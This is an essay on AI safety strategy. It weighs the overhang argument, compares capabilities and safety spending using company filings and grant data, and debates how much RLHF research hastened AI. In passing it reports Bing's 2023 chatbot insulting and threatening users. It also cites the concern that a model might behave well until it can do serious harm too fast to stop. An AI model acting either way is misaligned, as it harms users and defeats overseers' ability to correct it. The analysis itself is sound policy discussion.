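An overhang is unused potential, such as idle hardware or untried methods, that could allow a sudden jump in capability later. Some people argue that progress now is safer because it uses up this potential while AI is still weak. Ngo quotes Christiano, who wrote that low investment in language-model agents creates "dry tinder", and that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI and then catch up abruptly. Christiano also preferred that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If the richest company can raise $100 billion, it can immediately spend 100 times the necessary amount if the system costs $1 billion, but only ten times that amount if it costs $10 billion.

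Everyone agrees that faster progress now brings powerful AI sooner. A commenter who defended the argument said that progress will still be slower at each level of capability, because companies will have less hardware when they reach it. That could give people more months with nearly dangerous systems, when the commenter expects both alignment research and politics to be much easier.

For example, suppose dangerous AI would arrive in ten years if researchers held back, with six months between nearly dangerous systems and dangerous ones. If they don't hold back, it arrives in eight years, but the gap grows to 18 months. People lose three years of preparation before nearly dangerous systems exist and gain one year of preparation afterward. This trade is worth making only if a late year is worth more than three early ones. Soares would refuse it because he thinks the hardest research needs an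 early start.

Ngo objects that people can use the argument to excuse speeding up anything. Someone who wants to improve algorithms assumes that a hardware shortage will slow AI down later, and someone who wants more investment assumes that some other shortage will. He has met people in AI governance who considered starting a Europe-wide AI project, and others in the field have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers. If safety-minded people find a reason to speed up every input, no shortage will remain to slow AI down at the end. He says the simplest assumption is that progress takes time and that starting earlier leads to more progress.

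The hardware version held up longest, because chip factories take years to build. But Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the supply of hardware does respond to excitement about AI. He adds that many people in AI safety now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he argues that if it happens, everyone who sped up AI to reduce the hardware overhang will have helped bring it closer.

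The defender answered that even a software-only singularity would go more slowly with fewer chips, so an early start would still be better. This is a fair reply to Ngo's point about software, but it assumes that there would be fewer chips if it started early. Another participant in the thread thought that rapid self-improvement would most likely begin just as hardware spending was growing fastest, in the next two or three years. In that case, the attempts to use up the overhang came at almost the worst possible time. The defender had already conceded that impressive AI demonstrations could weaken the argument by attracting more investment in hardware.

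Marks defends most of Christiano's other reasoning but abandoned the arguments about overhang. He said they seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credited Ngo's point about software. A commenter who once found the overhang argument extremely convincing also changed position, and now doubts that AI would have moved much faster after a four-year delay just because chips had improved in the meantime.

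The overhang argument may hold in some cases, because untried methods can accumulate and using them early could make later progress smoother. But an alignment method that creates a popular product also attracts money for new chips, which can add to the hardware overhang it was meant to reduce. Anyone who defends a project this way has to name the unused resource and explain why the investment that follows won't build it up again.

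## How much is spent on each side

The ratio of 3,000 to one comes from dividing nearly everything large technology companies spend on AI by a small part of what people spend on safety. Most of the money spent on AI doesn't pay for research, and the usual safety figure excludes the AI companies' own safety teams. Comparing similar kinds of spending gives a ratio closer to 100 to one.

### Capital spending

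Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 on long-lasting assets (capital spending), mostly chips and data centres. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77%, by the Financial Times' count. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that they had spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, and put their plans for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion as of the end of October. A Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives $496.7 billion for the same nine months, about 4% less.

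Much of the equipment counted in capital spending has little to do with capabilities research. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, Microsoft rents computers to businesses that may only want to store their records, and Meta needs computers to run its social networks. Even the chips that run AI models are used a lot of the time to answer customers' requests. Capital spending also counts the whole cost of a purchase in one year. If a company buys $50 billion of chips that last five years, its capital spending on them is $50 billion in the first year and nothing in the next four, although it uses the chips in all five. When purchases are growing quickly, capital spending therefore overstates the cost of the equipment used that year.

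The four-company total is also too small in some ways, because it leaves out salaries, Chinese companies and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 sum going to its data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

### Private investment

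The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of American private investment in AI in 2025. Investors put this money into AI companies, which may spend it on salespeople or not spend it for years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

Adding private investment to capital spending would count some of the same money twice. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Suppose Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic uses the money to rent Google's chips, and Google buys more chips to meet the demand. The same billion could then count as private investment, research spending and capital spending.

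Contracts for future computing power are also a poor measure of current spending on capabilities research. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. About half is due through 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, but Anthropic hasn't spent it yet, and much of the capacity will serve customers.

### Research and training

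The closest measure of spending on capabilities research is what developers spend on training and studying models. Outsiders had to guess at this until October 2026, when Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. Journalists used it to work out how Anthropic divides its spending on computing. The table uses the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the table's second and third rows are estimates.

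| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two-thirds of the 2026 total went on training, research and internal use. Internal use includes both work on new models and ordinary business tasks. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and some of that code will have gone into new models and some into things like billing. The row also includes the computing power that Anthropic's safety researchers use, which Tom's Hardware doesn't separate from the rest.

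At the pace of the first half, this row comes to about $12 billion a year, not including researchers' salaries. The revenue and operating loss in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* imply that Anthropic spent about $17 billion running the company in the half-year, a little over half of it on computing.

If OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX each spend as much as Anthropic on training and research, the five together spend about $60 billion a year. This guess, based on one company, is probably too low for the whole of 2026, since Anthropic's computing costs in the second quarter were four times what they had been a year before. But $60 billion is about a twelfth of the four companies' capital spending, which supports the assumption in the budget argument's less favourable versions that about a tenth of the money contributes to frontier progress.

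### What outsiders spend on safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its yearly spending on technical safety peaked at about $82 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given about $144 million in total, and the Future of Life Institute about $39 million.

Governments have been major funders since 2023. The British government has put about $159 million into its AI Security Institute and the institute's grants for alignment research. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, has a $74 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Canada has committed $36.5 million to its institute and Australia $19.7 million, and the American National Science Foundation has given $20 million in research grants. Most of these sums cover several years, so their total is much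 larger than yearly spending.

Individually recorded grants from philanthropists, governments and companies came to about $335 million between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, or $134 million a year. Coefficient Giving's own totals exceed its individually recorded grants by an average of about $13 million a year. Adding that difference brings outside spending to roughly $150 million a year, in the middle of Lee's range of $100 million to $200 million.

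This figure is a minimum, because Coefficient Giving hasn't published its totals for 2025 and 2026, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists some funders with hundreds of millions of dollars. But funders don't always grant as much as they announce. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million when it was founded in 2022, and had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the company behind it collapsed that November.

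Counting grants by their label can also overstate spending on alignment research. Open Philanthropy's safety spending rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, mostly because of one $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. Open Philanthropy may have had good safety reasons for that grant, such as gaining a say in how OpenAI was run, but the grant didn't pay for $30 million of alignment research.

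Of all recorded grants since the field began, about 43% went to field-building, which includes fellowships, new institutes and funds that pass money on to others. Another 13% went to evaluations. So alignment research in the strict sense probably gets less than half of the outside money, although some field-building grants end up paying for it.

A total can also hide a shortage of funding for one approach. Grants recorded under interpretability come to about $1 million, compared with about $97 million for evaluations, though AI companies and general research grants also fund a lot of interpretability. A small budget for one approach matters little if another could do the same job, but much more if safety requires both. For example, a reliable system with the wrong goals is still dangerous, so generous funding for reliability can't make up for neglect of alignment.

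### What companies spend on safety

AI companies disclose much less about their safety budgets than about their revenue. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred. If there are 350, each costing $1 million a year in pay and overheads, companies spend $0.35 billion on safety staff. That is more than twice the funding from outside the companies, and the usual figure for safety spending, under $0.2 billion, excludes it.

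Computing power could add much more to safety spending. The five developers may spend $60 billion on computing for training and research, and one per cent of that is $0.6 billion, more than all the outside grants and company salaries combined. At Anthropic alone, each percentage point is about $120 million a year. The size of the safety budget therefore depends mostly on the share of computing used for safety, which outsiders don't know.

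A company's promise isn't a reliable guide to the share of its resources that goes to alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left.

Even a company that disclosed its spending would have to decide what counts as safety. If it counted all its RLHF, for example, its safety budget would be large and would grow whenever it trained a new chatbot. Robustness work is also hard to classify. One developer who was putting AI into hospital radiology clinics described building extra models to detect unusual scans and to check that each image showed the right body part. That is anomaly detection, a kind of safety research, but the clinics couldn't use the product without it.

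Machine-compiled wikis give totals for the whole field from about $100 million to over $1 billion, and much of the range comes from differences in what they count as safety spending. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives one of the higher estimates, $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. This includes $400 million to $700 million spent inside AI companies, with RLHF counted as safety work, as well as some military work and research on fairness. The page gives little evidence for these amounts. It also gives the ratio of capabilities to safety spending as between 100 and 150 to one, but its own figures, which include $100 billion for capabilities, work out to between 80 and 143 to one. The estimate is useful mainly for showing how high the total goes under a broad definition.

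### The academics Leech counts

Gavin Leech argued on the EA Forum that such totals miss most of the people who contribute. The effective altruism movement has brought few funders and researchers into AI safety, even compared with the size of a single academic subfield. Many academics work on problems with today's AI, such as robustness, and some of their results will help with the long-term problem even if they have never thought about it. Leech counted people rather than money, and discounted the academics' work by 80% because they were mostly trying to do something else.

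Suppose universities spend $2 billion a year on work of this kind, which counts as $0.4 billion after Leech's discount. Adding this to the $0.5 billion for outside grants and company safety staff brings the total to $0.9 billion, and the ratio of capabilities spending to that total falls by almost half.

The discount for research done without the danger in mind matters more than the number of academics. One person who replied to Leech thought such research might be only 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%. With those discounts, the same $2 billion counts as $1.8 billion or $40 million. Another critic thought people from the effective altruism movement did about 70% of the useful work, which would make the total about 1.4 times what they did. This critic expected the core problems to need close attention from people who were trying to solve them.

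The number of papers gives some support for a figure near $0.4 billion. Researchers posted 3,813 distinct AI safety papers online in 2025. If each paper took $100,000 of working time, together they cost about $0.38 billion. But some of these researchers work at AI companies or live on safety grants, so the other totals already include part of this money.

Leech is right that academic work belongs in the safety total at some discount. But indirect help to capabilities should then be counted too, since universities also train engineers and publish new methods that companies use. Most of the academic work he has in mind will continue whatever safety funders do, so counting it is more useful to a donor for judging how neglected the field is than for predicting what the next grant will achieve.

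### Low, middle and high ratios

| Ratio | Capability spending | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| High: about 4,900 to one | Four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, $730 billion | Outside funding only, $0.15 billion |
| Fairly high: about 1,500 to one | The same | Outside funding and company safety staff, $0.5 billion |
| Middle: about 120 to one | Training and research at five frontier developers, $60 billion | The same |
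| Low: about 40 to one | The same | As above, plus 1% of the developers' research computing and $0.4 billion of discounted academic work, $1.5 billion |

The high ratio compares unlike things. Its capabilities figure includes the cost of an Amazon warehouse, but its alignment figure leaves out Anthropic's alignment researchers. Lee's ratio of 3,000 to 1 has the same fault, since the $600 billion for capabilities is close to the cost of all the data centres, and the $0.2 billion for alignment is about what funders outside the AI companies give.

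The middle ratio is better, because both figures are for people and machines working on advanced AI. It still somewhat overstates the gap, since it includes the computing power for capabilities research but not for safety research. The low ratio corrects this with a guess about safety's share of computing. If developers gave safety research 5% of their research computing instead of 1%, the ratio would be about 15. EA Crux Project says Anthropic already gives it 5% to 8%, but offers no good evidence.

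On a fair comparison, capabilities spending is probably between 40 and 120 times alignment spending, though better spending data could plausibly change this estimate by a factor of three either way. Doubling the outside money for alignment to $0.3 billion would lower the middle estimate only to about 90 to one. Learning what Google and OpenAI spend on training could change it much more.

In the break-even model, with *a* equal to *b*, the largest harmless spillover falls from 3,000 to between 40 and 120. An ordinary alignment project is still well within that limit. But in the earlier example of 100 projects, one accident raised the average *k* to 100, which is far above 40 and close to 120.

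### Counting people

A headcount gives a much smaller ratio. EA Crux Project estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 people worldwide could contribute to frontier AI research. For safety, it gives 2,000 to 3,500 people in one place and 1,100 in another. These figures put the ratio of capabilities to safety between about 1.4 and 9 to one. If the safety side is instead Olson's few hundred company staff, the ratio is between about 10 and 30 to one.

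None of these counts is reliable, but Anthropic's staff numbers suggest that the ratio of capabilities to safety work really is smaller in headcount than in spending. Mint puts Anthropic's revenue at $6.6 million per employee over 12 months and $33 billion in total for the first nine months of 2026. Adding about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025 makes about $35 billion over 12 months, which implies a little over 5,000 employees, including salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. Five companies of that size would have about 25,000 employees, perhaps half of them technical. Even if all 12,500 technical employees worked on capabilities, they would outnumber 1,100 safety workers by only about 11 to one.

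Computing power explains most of the difference. Anthropic spends about $2 million a year per employee, whatever their job, on computing power for training, research and internal use. A safety researcher at a university or a small nonprofit may have almost no computing budget. The spending ratio therefore matters more if progress in AI comes mainly from chips than if it comes mainly from clever people, in which case safety is less neglected than the ratio suggests.

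### How fast each side is growing

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion (planned for 2026) | 77% |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion (first half of 2025) | $5.93 billion (first half of 2026) | almost 400% |
| Recorded safety grants | $121 million a year (2022–2023) | $134 million a year (2024 to mid-2026) | about 5% |
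| AI safety papers | 351 (2021) | 3,813 (2025) | about 80% |

The 77% rise in capability spending contradicts some versions of the budget argument, which suggest that this spending is already too large to grow much. At that rate, it doubles about every 15 months. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects more growth and thinks large cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

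In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' ordinary business brought in $144 billion more cash than they spent on equipment and buildings. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was $1.3 billion. They can no longer pay for a large increase from spare cash, so they will need faster-growing revenue, loans or new shares. They have started borrowing heavily, and together with Oracle they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Capability spending can double, though the claim that it can't grow a thousandfold is still correct.

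The growth is consistent with the claim that outside money makes little difference to capability spending. An extra $1 billion would have raised the four companies' capital spending by 0.24% in 2025 and would raise their planned 2026 spending by 0.14%. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. That cut was about ten times what outside funders and company safety staff account for in a year, yet it barely changed the total.

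The growth in capital spending does, however, give critics of alignment research a stronger argument. Between January and July 2026, the four companies raised their planned capital spending for the year by at least $80 billion. If the success of an alignment method had caused 1% of that increase, it would have added $0.8 billion, more than a year of outside funding plus the cost of company safety staff.

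Outside funding for safety research has grown far more slowly than capability spending. The 5% figure is rough, because one large multi-year grant can distort a whole period and funders haven't published all their grants for the last two years. But outside safety funding would have had to grow by more than half each year to keep up with spending on data centres, and the recorded grants show nothing close to that growth.

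The number of people working on safety has grown faster than the grants. EA Crux Project reports a rise from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which is about 40% a year, although its stated growth rate is 21% to 30%. The number of safety papers has grown roughly as fast as capital spending. Many of the papers probably come from academics who moved into a fashionable subject without new safety money, as Leech expected.

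The companies' own safety spending could change this comparison. If Anthropic gave safety the same share of its research computing in both years, its safety computing grew almost fivefold, much faster than the industry's capital spending. If it gave safety the same number of chips in both years, safety's share fell by about four-fifths. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to what happened, so they can say with some confidence only that safety funding from outside the companies has fallen behind.

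## What reinforcement learning from human feedback did for capabilities

RLHF is critics' main example of a cheap alignment project with a very large spillover into capabilities. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI turned it into a practical way to train language models. OpenAI then used it for ChatGPT, which quickly brought much more investment into AI. Guesses at how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result range from a few days to about four months.

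### How the method works

Pre-training, a language model's main training, teaches it to predict the next piece of a text. A model with only this training may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps, makes the model much more likely to answer.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one.
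2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*. The chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is usually taken to be 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices that people really made.
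3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point. Otherwise it tends to end up with strange text that scores well and that no person would like.

The main alternative to RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In RLHF, people rate the model's answers, which is usually easier than writing them, and the model also learns from the ratings what to avoid. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning first and then RLHF. Much of the argument about spillover concerns how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning.

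### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human comparisons of the programs' behaviour. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Before then, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered using feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

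| Work | Who led it | How it served alignment, according to those involved |
|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated robots, 2017 | Christiano | Groundwork for more ambitious methods |
| First language models with RLHF, 2019 | Geoffrey Irving | A step towards debate between AI systems |
| WebGPT, 2021 | John Schulman | A model that can look things up will be more honest |
| Anthropic's assistants, 2021–2022 | Anthropic | Alignment research needs a general-purpose system to work on |
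| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ryan Lowe | Models should do what their users intend |
| Sparrow, 2022 | Irving, at DeepMind | Human judgements can make a chatbot better aligned |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Schulman's team | No clear argument on record |

The early projects also produced things that any company building language models would want. Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for large models while colleagues were training GPT-2. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method on summarization until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then started applying it to products, and that work became InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, before the company released InstructGPT or ChatGPT.

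Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that ChatGPT combined InstructGPT's techniques with much of WebGPT's code. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch in safety terms.

Ngo says very little distinguishes the work in OpenAI's RLHF papers from what a far-sighted company interested only in capabilities would have done. He is just as critical of Anthropic's first paper, which set out to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. He thinks Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align. These are fair descriptions of the engineering, but they don't show that the alignment aims were insincere. Christiano wanted to build the same parts a company would want because he expected later alignment methods to need them.

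### The InstructGPT result

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper contains the best-known measurement of RLHF's effect. The company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs, then trained versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, on both. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or about 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions.

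RLHF added less than 2% to the computing used to pre-train the largest GPT-3. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. RLHF took another 60, and supervised fine-tuning alone took about 5. The paper concluded that, for the kinds of task OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models. A company that cared only about revenue could therefore also have chosen to spend more on alignment.

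However, the test used the same kind of ratings as the training. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, told Ngo that the model was probably overfitted to its raters, having learned what these particular people liked. OpenAI did check its models with contractors who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were similar to those of the original raters. That makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the original raters' tastes, though the new raters were judging the same sort of requests for the same company.

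People preferring a model's answers also doesn't show that the model is more capable. The small model didn't acquire the knowledge of a model 100 times its size. RLHF made models worse on some standard language tests, and OpenAI had to mix ordinary pre-training text back in to recover most of the loss. RLHF mainly made it easier for people to use abilities the model already had. That improvement can be enough to attract customers and investors, but it brings dangerous AI closer only indirectly, through the money they provide.

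### Christiano's reasons

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended RLHF research eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge what a model does and train it towards what they like. He always expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But many proposed remedies, including debate, also require a model to learn from expensive judgements.

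He therefore wanted to build the simple version first, so that researchers could study how it fails instead of only arguing about it. He thought most audiences would find warnings about subtle failures unconvincing while models still had obvious faults that nobody had tried to fix. Alignment researchers would also get practice at turning theory into working systems, which they would need even if the final method looked nothing like RLHF.

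Some critics say that RLHF hides a model's problems by training away the symptoms. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He compares leaving AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow its development, to opposing tax code improvements so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

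He accepts that if no method based on human judgement can ever work, most of the benefits he claims aren't real, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that no such method can work.

Christiano himself gave a more damaging argument in the discussion under his post. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected interesting results from debate and similar methods on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. So alignment researchers could have left RLHF to the companies, worked on something better suited to small models, and come back later. Ngo is harsher, saying that the next step, roughly speaking, never came. Anthropic instead gave more and more of the judging to AI systems, starting with a method called Constitutional AI.

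*Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* is sympathetic to RLHF but argues that more research on it can't solve alignment alone, because it doesn't help when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or when a single failure would be a catastrophe. If other methods dealt with those problems, though, it could matter a great deal whether RLHF needed thousands of careful ratings or millions. So the benefit of the early work depends heavily on research that people still have to do.

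### Would supervised training have done nearly as well?

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF. He attributes the effect to free access, the chat format, and the fact that few people had noticed how good language models had become. If he is right, RLHF deserves little blame for what followed ChatGPT's release.

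Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 gives a rough test of what reinforcement learning added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on answers that raters had scored highly, and text-davinci-003, released just before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the newer model. One user who had tried to get good dialogues out of the older model found ChatGPT clearly better. But the models' pre-training data may also have differed. The older model also learned from human ratings, so a modest gap doesn't show that ratings mattered little.

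Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, saying that the 175-billion-parameter model in the comparison had already received supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would be strong evidence that RLHF does something supervised training can't. But Ngo appears to have misread the paper. Its headline comparison is with ordinary GPT-3, though it also includes a large supervised model as a common baseline for the others. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries is better evidence for Ngo's position, because its models trained with human feedback beat much larger ones that had only supervised training.

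The other evidence is the chatbot Microsoft released for its Bing search engine in February 2023, which was soon insulting and threatening users. Ngo says Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and takes the result as a sign that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public. The claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF goes back to a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models didn't. Microsoft also kept the product on the market by limiting the length of conversations, so a company could release a badly behaved chatbot if it had to.

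Bing still suggests why the average comparison may understate RLHF's effect. One participant in the discussion guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many more bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how bad its worst answers are. If so, RLHF could make only a modest difference in a side-by-side test and still determine whether a cautious company releases a chatbot.

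Ngo's last piece of evidence comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said he hadn't expected Sparrow to work because just using reinforcement learning seemed too easy. He now says of the raw models, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing RLHF with raw models, not with models that had good supervised training. His surprise is better evidence about timing. If the head of a leading laboratory thought the idea wouldn't work, that laboratory might have taken much longer to try it without Irving.

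### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano says his group worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that other people would have done so once it was. He believes, for example, that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, would have built RLHF or something equally good. If companies had never adopted RLHF, he thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

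Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that Schulman was a poor example because he cared about safety too. Habryka thought Schulman might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka also pointed out that, between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF work except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is another exception, but Irving led it. Both cases fit Habryka's account that a small group of people who knew one another carried the method from company to company.

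Without alignment researchers, someone else would probably have discovered the method before long. GPT-3 was the first model good enough to make a general chatbot attractive, and it came out only two and a half years before ChatGPT. A company trying to improve how its product behaves will sooner or later try asking people which answers they prefer. The history suggests that RLHF would have arrived perhaps a year or two later if none of the alignment researchers had worked on it, and that the delay would have been much shorter if only Christiano hadn't.

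### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after an analyst estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

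Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. So many things had influenced AI investment, including better chips and Google's decisions, that if each got credit on this scale they would add up to far more than the total variation. Habryka then explained his reasoning:

- The world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies.
- That amount could easily vary by half from year to year.
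- About half of the variation depended on which products succeeded, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT, by far the biggest AI product of recent years, could account for 8% to 20% of that, which is $10 billion.

Once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, Christiano was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%. He also withdrew part of his statistical objection, because many independent influences of $10 billion can fit within a yearly variation of $100 billion. Another commenter thought the totals were too high and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If so, $10 billion would be a much larger share.

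The two still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released it, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the new money was three to five times as relevant to AGI as ordinary AI investment, and he gave some weight to a much worse race between companies. He worried most about that race, because it brought in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading labs at the time. Someone replied that the same shock might lead the public, and even those two companies, to support regulation.

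Christiano later guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He added that people taking notice of AI earlier might even be a good thing.

### Comparing the spillover with the break-even

Nobody has published what the research cost. If it cost $10 million, a $10 billion effect implies a spillover *k* of 1,000, and if it cost $100 million, *k* is 100. Ten million dollars would cover 20 people for one year at $500,000 each, but $100 million would be more realistic for the whole effort at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

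The break-even model compares *k* with the ratio of the two budgets. Outside funders were spending roughly $0.1 billion a year on AI safety at the time. The table uses Habryka's figures for investment in 2023 and the ratio of 100 that Ajeya Cotra gave in 2021. As before, *a* is the benefit of 1% more safety spending and *b* is the harm of 1% more capability spending.

| Assumptions | Break-even *k* | RLHF cost $10 million (*k* = 1,000) | RLHF cost $100 million (*k* = 100) |
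|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of 2023, *a* equals *b* | 2,000 to 5,000 | Net good | Net good |
| Investment of 2023, *a* is a tenth of *b* | 200 to 500 | Net harm | Net good |
| Cotra's ratio, *a* equals *b* | 100 | Net harm | About even |

Cotra's ratio probably makes RLHF look too harmful, because the extra money arrived in 2023, when the industry was much larger than in 2021. But the ratio is closer to what a researcher could have known when deciding whether to do the work. Habryka's weighting of three to five makes every result worse. With it, the cheaper project roughly breaks even in the first row, as does the more expensive one in the second. Giving RLHF only half the credit for ChatGPT offsets some of the effect of that weighting.

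The two men's estimates in weeks lead to a similar result without any figure for investment. A year's work by the whole safety field breaks even if it brings AI one year closer, so a $10 million project, which is a tenth of that work, breaks even at about five weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is below this break-even point, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is well above it. For a $100 million project the break-even point is a year, and both estimates are below it. If *a* is a tenth of *b*, the break-even points fall to four days for the smaller project and five weeks for the larger one.

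The model assumes that every alignment dollar buys an average amount of safety, so RLHF looks ten times as beneficial if it cost $100 million as it does if it cost $10 million. The real benefit doesn't depend on how much was spent. Someone who thinks RLHF taught the field very little about aligning powerful systems should assign it a small benefit in either case, and then even Christiano's estimate of a few weeks could outweigh it.

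### Months or years

Christiano thought it more sensible to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. For example, the success of RLHF might have added $10 billion a year to AI investment, but only until another company would have released an equally successful chatbot without help from alignment researchers.

| Delay without the alignment work | Extra investment | *k* at a cost of $10 million | *k* at a cost of $100 million |
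|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2.5 billion | 250 | 25 |
| 1 year | $10 billion | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 years | $30 billion | 3,000 | 300 |

With a delay of three months, RLHF is clearly below the break-even range of 2,000 to 5,000 at either research cost, and even at the lower cost it is near the bottom of the stricter range of 200 to 500. With a delay of three years, RLHF at the lower cost may exceed the first range and is far above the second. Disagreement about the delay can therefore matter as much as a tenfold disagreement about the research cost.

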